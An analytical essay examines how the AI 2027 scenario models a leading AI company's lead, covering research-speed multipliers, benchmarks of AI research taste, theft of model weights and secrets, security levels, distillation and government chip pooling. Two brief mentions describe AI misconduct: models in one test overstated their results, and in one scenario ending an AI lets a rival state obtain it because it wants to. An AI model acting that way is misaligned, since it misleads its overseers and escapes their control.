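All these gaps depend on the multipliers, and the evidence for those is thin. For an AI that matches the best human researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at about 25. They start with a company whose staff all think and work 30 times faster. Experiments take as long as before, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. They estimate that this cuts the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They then reduce the total to account for lost diversity, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The result is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

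A second method, based on interviews with five people who had worked at leading AI companies, gave 24. A third, which multiplied separate guesses about factors such as debugging and smaller experiments, gave 417. The forecasters discarded that result because it felt too high, which is reasonable but shows how much the forecast depends on intuition.

The estimate of how much research would slow with fewer chips started from a Slack poll of six safety researchers. Their median answer was that research would run at 60% of its present pace with a tenth of the hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought researchers at the leading companies depend more on computing power. They also asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as their company's best researcher rather than its median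 one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with about half of the gain coming from "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The multiplier of 250 comes from applying the gain from taste twice more.

If DeepCent were two months behind OpenBrain, it would be 16 months of human-pace progress behind if OpenBrain's progress multiplier had been 8 throughout that time, and 23 years behind if it had been 139. A reader can therefore accept the story's two-month lag but reject its estimate of how much progress that lag represents.

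If the AI Futures Project's later, lower estimate of AI's early help with research is right, the capability gap between the leader and its rivals would start to widen later than in *AI 2027*, but perhaps just as abruptly.

### Diminishing returns and ceilings

The multiplier keeps rising only if AIs get better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder. Researchers summarise this with r, the number of times the value of the AIs' research labour doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. On a fixed set of chips, each doubling of that value takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

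Take two companies with equal hardware, one a month behind the other, and suppose that research accumulates in proportion to the value of the AIs' labour. The leader's first doubling takes four months. Its accumulated research, as a multiple of its rival's, is then:

| r | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.13 |

The rival is one month behind in every cell. With r = 2 it falls further behind in relative terms, with r = 1 the ratio stays constant, and with r = 0.5 the leader's advantage slowly becomes unimportant. So whether a lead compounds depends mostly on r.

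Estimates of r vary a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland's is about 4. They report that Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, lowered his estimate from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by 2025. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, put r near or below 1 once they allowed for the computing power and data that research needs. If r did start above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency. In that case better software could never put the leader more than about ten times ahead, and a rival with ten times as many chips could make up the difference.

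Much of the dispute is about what counts as an improvement. Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power the algorithms of 2025 need to match the AIs of 2015. Kokotajlo and Lifland would instead measure how much more the algorithms of 2015 would need to match the AIs of 2025. That amount might be enormous, since the old algorithms may be unable to reach some new abilities however much computing power they were given. They compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best engines. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such cases, which they think is far too little.

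Their point about new abilities seems right, but it doesn't by itself give an r of 4. That figure comes from assuming that ten years of research would produce an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and that five more years of human work would produce one as good as the best. Over those five years, total research grows by half, or 0.6 doublings, while the value of its labour grows about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4. If the second step took ten years, r would be 2.3. Their 80% interval for this step is one to 25 years, and at 25 years r is 1.3, almost the same as Davidson's latest estimate. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear from their main estimates, and much of the difference comes from uncertainty about how long the second step would take.

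Davidson's estimate would produce a much smaller gap than the one in *AI 2027*. He gives a 50% chance that, after full automation, AIs could fit three years of normal progress into one. At that pace, a two-month lag equals six months of normal progress.

Software progress must eventually reach some limit. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a hundredfold multiplier exhausts years of possible research within weeks. Once the leader reaches the limit, a rival two months behind will reach it two months later, provided that it goes through the same stages at the same speed. The capability gap then closes completely, however large it had become. The leader therefore has a window about as long as the original lag to use its advantage.

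In September 2027 OpenBrain expects to reach the limits of Agent-4's design. If OpenBrain found no better design, DeepCent could catch up by the end of the year. In the race ending, Agent-4 works out how its own mind functions and rewrites itself as Agent-5, which postpones those limits. OpenBrain's lead therefore depends on someone finding a new approach as the old one reaches its limits.

A ceiling on the multiplier does not let the rival catch up; only a limit on what AIs can do does that. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the multiplier keeps rising to 1,000,000 by 2035, but they think the story would be much the same if it levelled off at 1,000. At that level, the leader still makes progress a thousand times faster than people could, so a rival three months behind stays 250 years of human-pace progress behind.

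### Chips for experiments

Even a very large staff of AI researchers has to wait for experiments, and adding more researchers doesn't help if they have no chips to test their ideas on. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, each better at AI research than any person, but algorithmic progress is only 50 times as fast as it would be without them. Dean forecasts that the leading company will put 6% of its computing power into experiments in 2026 and 35% by late 2027, while the share that runs the AI researchers rises only from 4% to 6%.

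Some critics apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to argue that if one task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research as a whole can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AIs don't have to do the same tasks in the same proportions. If an AI chooses experiments that are twice as informative, it learns twice as much from the same number, even if each takes as long as before. This is a good answer if AIs can choose experiments much better than the best people, but the critics are closer to the truth if AIs' skill at this levels off near the top of the human range.

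The more this bottleneck limits research, the more the lag depends on how many chips each project has. A rival with abundant AI labour but little hardware would be slower than the leader was at every stage, while one with more hardware than the leader had at the same stage would catch up even if its AIs were no better than the leader's had been.

A company's total computing power can overstate what it has for research, because much of it serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's hardware grew about seventeenfold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power that year for research and training, and the other half to serve users. Dean had expected users to get only 30%, and forecasts that their share will fall to 13% in late 2027 if the leader keeps racing. A company that serves many customers could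 therefore nearly double its research hardware by turning them away, but it would lose most of its revenue, and its rivals could do the same.

New methods also don't help a company until it has trained an AI that uses them. OpenBrain largely avoids this delay by updating its models almost continuously instead of starting giant new training runs. The AI Futures Project added the need for training to its forecasting model in 2026 and found that very fast takeoffs became less likely. If training takes a month or two, a company with a two-month lead may be only one model ahead, even if its AIs have since come up with many new ideas.

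Real training runs have been much smaller than those in the story. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In the story, OpenBrain uses 4 × 10^27, at least forty times as many, to train Agent-1, which it finishes in early 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He nonetheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

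The two statements are consistent if companies need chips mainly to discover methods and far fewer to use them. A follower short of chips would then be slow to discover new methods but could quickly train a competitive model once it knew the right one. The leader's advantage would therefore be easier to lose than the difference in hardware suggests.

Kaplan's account also affects the research multiplier implied by METR's findings on Anthropic. That multiplier is about 2.4 if algorithms supply half of normal progress, but 1.9 is enough to explain the same speed-up if they supply 80%. With either multiplier, a six-month lag amounts to only 11 to 14 months of progress at human pace, roughly the same as in the story's 2026 and far less than in its 2027.

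### What AI researchers could do in 2026

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best measurement of research taste so far. Its test contains eight open-ended problems like those that AI companies work on. To separate taste from programming skill, the test has each model design experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same one for every model, writes the code and reports back. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

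The score is the expert's experimental computing divided by the AI's for the same result, so an AI that needs half as much has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 still has the taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist in January 2027. Real AIs therefore seem to be ahead of the story in designing experiments, although Sherburn's experts may have been weaker than a leading company's staff.

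Since December 2025 the best models' score has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before. If a rival's AIs followed the old trend six months behind the leader's, the leader would get about 1.35 times as much as the rival out of each hour of experimental computing. On the new trend, the same six-month lag would give the leader four times as much. This looks like a real case of the mechanism in *AI 2027*, but the interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the leader's advantage could be anywhere from about twofold to more than elevenfold.

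Sherburn also measured how good the AIs' final results were, and found that performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Late in a project, large amounts of computing often produce small gains, so an AI that is only slightly better may reach the expert's result far sooner. A leader's advantage could therefore be growing quickly in how little computing it needs to reach a known level, but slowly in how far it can go beyond that level. The faster trend matters if chips for experiments are the main constraint, but the slower one is the better guide if the next advance needs a result that no amount of ordinary experimenting will produce.

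TasteVal gives every AI its research problem, and AIs have done worse when they had to do more of the work themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described an attempt to have AIs invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent one.

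In another test, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents received the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of answers that differ from their own. Still, as in Epoch AI's test, the agents could run the research but didn't find what the human researchers had found.

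Choosing what to work on also remains difficult for AIs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which people tended to agree. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. An original idea counts against the AI if nobody happened to pursue it, which makes this test harsher than it looks.

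Together, these results fit a multiplier of about two better than a multiplier of ten. AIs save a lot of labour and can get more out of an experiment than an expert can, but people still supply many of the ideas that open new lines of research. While this is true, a company's lead depends partly on its researchers, and a rival can hire some of them.

The effect on the lead also depends on who can use the AIs. The models in these tests were mostly available to paying customers, and a rival that rents the leader's best AI gets much of the same speed-up. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain ends this by keeping Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 to itself, leaving competitors with their own weaker models. OpenBrain's research multiplier adds to its lead only to the extent that it exceeds the multiplier competitors can get from AIs they build, rent or steal.

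## What theft does to a lead

A project that is behind can also catch up by stealing the leader's work. Stolen model weights give it one finished AI, and stolen algorithmic secrets help it build the next one. How much it catches up depends on how good the stolen AI is at research and how many chips the project has to run that AI and test new ideas.

### Weights and secrets

A stolen weights file doesn't contain the methods or data used to build the AI, and the leader's next model soon makes it out of date. Stolen secrets take longer to help the thief, who still has to train a model with them, but a good method can improve every later model too.

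Aschenbrenner discussed the theft of both model weights and algorithmic secrets in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". He thought that stealing GPT-4 would do China little good without knowing how it was made. He worried most about the theft of an AI that could do AI research, just before a takeoff. China could then automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". In *AI 2027*, the weights also become more valuable as the models get better at AI research. China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing Agent-1 in early 2026. A year later, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research.

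In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered secrets the more urgent problem, because American companies were already working on the methods that later AIs would need. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. At that rate, the tenfold to hundredfold advantage he had in mind corresponds to two to four years of secret progress. He also guessed that American export controls make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies. By his figures, one year's worth of leaked methods would offset this.

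Stolen secrets help a country little if it has no AI project that can use them. In the story, Russian spies also routinely steal secrets from American companies, but Russia gains almost nothing because it has no notable AI project of its own.

### The theft of Agent-2

By mid-2026 in the story, Chinese spies have been stealing OpenBrain's secrets for years, and DeepCent is still about six months behind. The Chinese government then plans to steal model weights as well. It expects to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. It can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain becoming too well protected. It waits, and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

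*Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives research multipliers that suggest why waiting to steal Agent-2 was attractive. The midpoints between its figures for December 2025 and December 2026 are about 1.6 for OpenBrain and 1.3 for DeepCent, so stealing Agent-1 would have made DeepCent's research about a quarter faster. Stealing Agent-2 in February 2027 roughly doubles DeepCent's research speed, raising its multiplier from 1.5 to 3. On speed alone, waiting was better unless China expected its chance of success to fall by more than three-quarters. An early theft would have sped up DeepCent's research more than half a year sooner, but Agent-1 was about to become obsolete.

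| Research multiplier | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's | 75% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The theft in February briefly brings DeepCent's lag close to zero, since DeepCent has OpenBrain's newest AI and only needs to get it running. The lag starts to grow again when OpenBrain builds Agent-3, and in August, half a year after the theft, it is two months. Summaries of the story often leave out this sequence and say that the theft cuts the lag from six months to two.

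In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead grows after the theft mainly because DeepCent is short of chips. OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power at the time of the theft. DeepCent also has to combine several kinds of weaker chips, which are hard to connect, and its training software is slower and fails more often. Agent-2, the stolen model, is good at solving such problems. Within about a month DeepCent uses its hardware almost as efficiently as OpenBrain does, but it still has only half as much computing power.

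A rough calculation shows that this is enough to explain the two months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of how research slows with fewer chips implies that a company with half the hardware works at about 76% of the speed. If DeepCent makes no progress in the first month and then goes through each stage at 76% of OpenBrain's speed, after six months it has covered 3.8 months of OpenBrain's path and is 2.2 months behind. With as many chips as OpenBrain, it would have been one month behind. With twice as many, it would have caught up by about June.

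The calculation leaves out the growth of DeepCent's hardware and the secrets its spies keep sending, including the design of Agent-3. Both would shorten the lag somewhat. But the calculation helps explain why Aschenbrenner, who thought China might build far more computing power than the United States, feared that the United States would lose the race outright through theft. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent falls behind again because it has fewer chips than the company it steals from.

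If the theft had not happened and DeepCent had stayed six months behind, its AI in August would have had a multiplier of three, as OpenBrain's did in February. Instead it has a multiplier of ten. DeepCent's two-month lag in August equals 33 months of progress at human pace, and a six-month lag would have equalled about 55. The theft therefore shortened the lag by two-thirds but the capability gap by only 40%, because OpenBrain made most of its progress over those six months in the last two.

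### Security levels in the forecast

RAND, an American research institute, grades security from 1 to 5 by the strongest attacker it can stop. Level 3 is meant to stop major criminal groups and industrial spies who have about ten professionals and up to $1 million. Level 4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of capable intelligence agencies. Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which may involve a thousand people and $1 billion.

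Dean rates each company's security separately for its weights and its secrets. A company has level 4 for weights, for example, if it has a 95% chance of stopping a level 4 attacker from stealing its frontier model in under two months. For secrets, it needs a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte (about 150 words of English) of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month's research.

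Secrets are therefore much harder to protect. Dean says the data volumes differ by a factor of around a million, but the figures given, one kilobyte and two terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. The error hardly affects the conclusion, because people can also carry secrets in their heads, as about a thousand employees of the leading company could in 2024.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
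|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenBrain staff who know the main secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The table makes the theft of February 2027 unsurprising, because OpenBrain can keep out criminals but the attacker is a state. DeepCent protects its own secrets badly until 2027 because it has little that OpenBrain would want, and Chinese companies gain more from sharing methods than they lose through leaks. Even the last column may be optimistic, since the text of the forecast dates level 5 protection for OpenBrain's secrets to 2028.

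Repeated attempts also make theft more likely. If a company has a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts, it has only a 60% chance of stopping them all. Real attempts aren't independent, because a company learns from those it detects, but the levels give little information about how well a company would withstand several years of persistent attacks.

Dean expects that raising the security of model weights from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, even if the government made it a top priority, but the evidence for this is thin. Dean asked ten participants in a security forecasting session what would happen if the American government found out that China had stolen an AI with very strong hacking skills. On average, they gave a 33% chance that the government would intervene urgently and reach level 5 within six months. Their answer doesn't separate whether the government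 would act from how fast it could, and Dean's 12-month estimate is a guess based on it.

A larger poll surveyed 27 people at a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Fifteen doubted that an entire AI project could reach level 5 in under six months with a budget of more than $100 billion, and six thought it could. Seventeen agreed that no company would secure its weights to that level without government help and a legal requirement or strong incentive. The forecast also reports that 21 of the 27 expected a state to steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and that two disagreed.

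People who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried about theft than security experts in general, but they may also know more about these companies. The question they answered covered the whole period up to 2030. The early date of February 2027 and the timing just before AI research speeds up are the scenario's own assumptions. A theft two years earlier, of a model that could barely help with research, would have changed the lead very little.

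### Does poor security give the lead away?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that thousands of people at the leading AI companies knew important secrets, and that the companies had almost no background checks or internal barriers. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI company, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026.

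He nevertheless thought the secrets could be defended. Perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a breakthrough, and some trading firms keep secrets that a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation. A company may be unwilling to slow its research by 10% for security, since it would fall behind its American competitors. But if every company slowed by 10%, the country would keep a lead that grows at 90% of full speed, which is much better than one that China keeps stealing. He thought protecting weights against a determined state would require the government.

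This is a good argument for common rules, because each company's security slows its own research while its rivals share the benefit. But the 10% is an illustration, and the true figure could be much higher. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, argues that state-proof security would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. If it halved research speed, a company would need a large lead to adopt it without falling behind. Aschenbrenner answers that the government will eventually insist on such measures, and that a crash programme will then set companies back more than a gradual one would have.

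In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies learn OpenBrain's secrets throughout 2025 and 2026, but OpenBrain still keeps its six-month lead. This fits Aschenbrenner's account if better security would have put OpenBrain further ahead. He expected American companies that kept their secrets to be years ahead, so in his view a six-month lead is what remains after the leaks.

The lags measured in 2026, mostly between three and eight months, look more like those in his leaky scenario than in his secure one, but they are only weak evidence that he was right about the cause. His forecast of a leak is also hard to score, because a successful spy copies material without removing the original, and outsiders can't tell how much was copied.

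### Why China steals only once

In *AI 2027*, China steals no more model weights after February, even though OpenBrain builds much better models over the next seven months. After the theft, OpenBrain limits how much data can leave its data centres. By May, another theft of the same kind would take more than three months, and American intelligence agencies are confident they would notice preparations for anything more ambitious.

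Critics have called the scenario naive for leaving out a second theft. They argue that China should be able to steal from OpenBrain again, since it has done so once, already has people inside the company and knows how it builds its models. The writers thought a second theft was very plausible and considered the choice a toss-up. They decided against it because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and especially slower, and because China had less to gain when it was only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027.

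How long a theft takes matters as much as how difficult it is. A theft that takes longer than the thief's lag behind the leader gains nothing, at least if the thief ends up with the model as it was when the theft began. If China starts to copy Agent-3 in June and finishes in September, it gets OpenBrain's AI from June. But DeepCent is two months behind, so by September its own AI is already as good as OpenBrain's was in July.

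The second consideration is less convincing. The capability gap keeps widening, so quickly stealing Agent-4 that autumn would close a far larger gap than stealing Agent-2 did. China's incentive to steal therefore grows through the year, although its lag in months hardly changes. China might accept a high risk of detection to get Agent-4, particularly as the two countries are already close to open conflict.

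The dispute therefore depends on whether a second theft would take longer than the lag. One reader who had commented on the scenario before its release later guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training, and probably the full weights too. He reasoned that developers had begun to train smaller models for longer, and that a thief might be able to compress what it steals. Dean also has the frontier model shrink from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December. Other things being equal, halving the file size would cut the copying time from three months to six weeks, which is less than DeepCent's lag.

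The same reader accepted that a single theft was possible, though less likely. OpenBrain has only three main models before its security reaches level 5 in December, so two thefts would mean losing most of them. An operation that takes months can also happen only a few times in a takeoff this fast. A slower takeoff would give China time for more attempts, but it would also give OpenBrain longer to build its defences.

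If the reader is right, OpenBrain's two-month lead in the autumn of 2027 is probably too long. The company would have to decide what to do about Agent-4 while a rival was level with it or a few weeks behind. In the four-way race scenario, China obtains Agent-4 only because the AI wants it to, not by defeating OpenBrain's security.

### Training on the leader's outputs

A rival can learn from an AI without stealing any files. In *distillation*, developers train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor with access to the stronger model can do it by sending that model a very large number of questions. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes distillation today as a kind of synthetic data, meaning AI-written training text.

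American companies and officials made several accusations of AI theft in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April on a White House memo that made similar charges against mostly Chinese groups. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named six companies.

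The US intelligence advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the advisory's claim that the companies spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' model development. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation but did not claim that it had ordered it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

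The accusers have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and Washington wants to keep its lead over China. Still, the advisory says which American models each company used and roughly when, so the charges are more specific than a general complaint about copying. It is much less clear how many months the copying saved.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and that a company with few chips has a chance of overtaking only if it has better methods or data of its own. Catching up could make it easier to overtake later. This kind of copying matters most for the race if it helps companies with few chips much more than those with many, which seems likely because the leader has no stronger AI to copy.

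A rival that relies on copying a model's answers can't fully catch up, because nobody outside the company can question the model before its release. If the company uses a new model privately for two months, and the rival then needs two months to collect answers and train on them, the rival stays at least four months behind. This would fit many of the lags that analysts measured in 2026, though so would other explanations.

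The Next Web reports that Z.ai allegedly drew billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in September and scored just below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's scale for hacking ability. This result would be expected if copying helped Z.ai catch up, but a single score isn't enough to show that it did.

The other case concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. Defense One reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of trying to take proprietary functions from Anthropic's Fable model. Claude Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only in the last weeks of work on Kimi K3, so they probably explain little of that model's performance. They could have contributed more to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

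Copying may be especially useful for reasoning. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls step-by-step reasoning the most expensive ability to build and the one where American companies lead most clearly. A rival could transfer much of a model's ability into its own model if a large part of that ability comes from the later training that teaches reasoning, but would gain less if most of it comes from the huge initial training run. The early reader of *AI 2027* thought that Dean's forecast had overlooked this kind of copying and that including it would make a moderate difference.

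In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. That lag needs no correction for copying, because it is close to what analysts measured when companies were apparently already copying outputs. But in January 2027 OpenBrain stops releasing its best AI, so DeepCent has nothing new to copy. Its lag should then begin to grow, which makes the theft of Agent-2 matter more than it would if DeepCent could stay six months behind without it.

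In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. OpenBrain's American competitors might considerably shorten their six-month lag by training on Agent-3-mini's answers, a possibility that Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explore. DeepCent would gain less because it already has AIs close to the full Agent-3.

### Thefts and security up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. *AI 2027* places the theft two months later, so the lack of a confirmed theft doesn't yet count against the scenario. A secret theft is also possible. The ten participants in Dean's forecasting session gave slightly less than even odds that the American government would discover a theft of weights within a month, and a government or company that discovered one might not disclose it.

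Aschenbrenner mentioned one of the thefts of secrets that have reached the courts. A Chinese national copied AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023, and the American government announced the arrest in 2024. The copying happened even though Google had better security than most AI companies. But court cases reveal only the spies who get caught, and they rarely show whether a competitor built anything with what was taken. They support the claim that secrets leak but provide almost no evidence of how many months a competitor gains from the leaks.

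The companies' security is harder to compare with the forecast. Dean, an outsider, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for the security of their model weights in December 2024, with Google perhaps at level 3, and expected the leading company to reach level 3 during 2026. Google DeepMind's level 0 from 2024 is on a different scale, where level 3 is roughly what a company needs to defend against North Korea and level 4 gives it a chance against the most capable states.

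Level 5 is still a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, who are working on a technical roadmap. One of its leaders said in the talk *Security*, published by FAR.AI, that the aim was to give American companies the option of level 5 within three years. Dean's figure of 12 months is for an emergency in which the government gives its full support, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But a target of three years just to make level 5 available suggests that a government that waits for a theft before acting may need more than the one year it gets in the story.

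Attackers have gained better tools. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. No one was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-guarded AI company would be a harder target. The result is still a problem for RAND's scale, which describes attackers by their staff and budgets. If an AI can do the work of an expert team for a few hundred dollars, groups that RAND would place at level 2 or 3 become more dangerous, and a company's security level can fall even if its defenses stay the same.

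Defenders can use the same AIs to find and fix weaknesses, and American companies get the strongest ones first. The best Chinese model was still four to five months behind on cyber tests in autumn 2026. A lead in AI therefore gives a company some protection against theft, if it uses its best models on its own defences before a rival has anything comparable.

If a rival had stolen a frontier model and put it on sale, the measured lag should have fallen to almost nothing. Kimi K3 came closest to closing the gap in July, but it still scored below the newest American models. A rival that used a stolen model only for its own research would be much harder to detect, at least until it released its next model.

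## How governments enlarge, protect or attack a lead

A government can change a lead without theft by gathering its country's chips under one company, stopping a rival from buying more chips, or damaging the rival's project. The governments in *AI 2027* try all three, mostly in the second half of 2027.

### Pooling a country's chips

In *AI 2027*, China starts pooling its AI companies' work in mid-2026, and the merger takes about a year. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide up tasks, so that one campus trains a new model while another runs experiments. By August 2027 DeepCent's group uses about three-quarters of China's AI computing power, up from almost half. If research speed depends on chips as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, the larger share makes DeepCent's research about 17%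 faster, on top of the gain from ordinary hardware growth.

The American government moves later. When someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, the president's advisers from the technology industry argue that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By August the White House has a plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors if the country's lead is in danger. It carries out a version of this plan only in the slowdown ending, in November, after OpenBrain has gone back to a safer and less capable model. The government shuts down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and has them sell OpenBrain most of their computing power.

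OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The rest of the United States' 70% share is scattered among small clusters, tied up in critical uses or too hard to secure. OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's computing power, up from twice as much. By the same estimate, OpenBrain's research would be 1.9 times as fast as DeepCent's if both had equally good AIs, up from 1.3 times.

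The two companies are level in December. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI multiplies research speed by 200 and DeepCent's by 150. OpenBrain's multiplier was probably about 70 in January. If it grew exponentially from there, it passed 150 about eight days before it reached 200, so OpenBrain leads by only about eight days. At these speeds, eight days of research equal about four years at human pace.

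The scenario's other numbers imply a longer lead. If OpenBrain had gone through each stage 1.9 times as fast as DeepCent since December, DeepCent would be almost a month behind by February. Kokotajlo and colleagues may have allowed for the time needed to connect other companies' data centres, or for slower progress from building AIs whose reasoning people can read. Either way, their estimate of how much a sudden merger achieves is fairly conservative.

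Pooling is also a one-time gain. Once OpenBrain has most of the American chips, it can increase its share of the world's chips only if the United States builds or buys new ones faster than everyone else. Centralisation lets DeepCent protect its single site sooner than OpenBrain can protect many, but one successful attack on that site could do more damage, so DeepCent has to work more cautiously.

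### What the Defense Production Act allows

The White House bases its plan on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The parts still in force let the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them first, allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, pay companies to expand production, and demand information from them. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the last of these powers to make AI developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

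The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. A priority order for computing time could still put OpenBrain ahead of a cloud company's other customers. It is much less clear that the Act lets a president close a competitor's research project or hand over its data centres. The August plan to "take" those data centres therefore seems to go beyond the law. According to a note in the scenario, the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted.

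In November the chief executives agree not to sue, accept token payments, and get positions in the merged project. The Act gives the government a threat and some legal cover, but the merger depends mostly on this bargain. Shareholders might still object to token payments for such valuable assets. The timeline of about a month is one of the scenario's more demanding assumptions.

### Aschenbrenner's national project

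In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner predicted that even without such an emergency, the United States would by 2027 or 2028 have some form of government AI project, which he called "The Project". His main reason was that no government would leave a weapon this powerful to a start-up. He thought the project need not involve literal nationalisation and might look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to pay for enormous amounts of chips and power.

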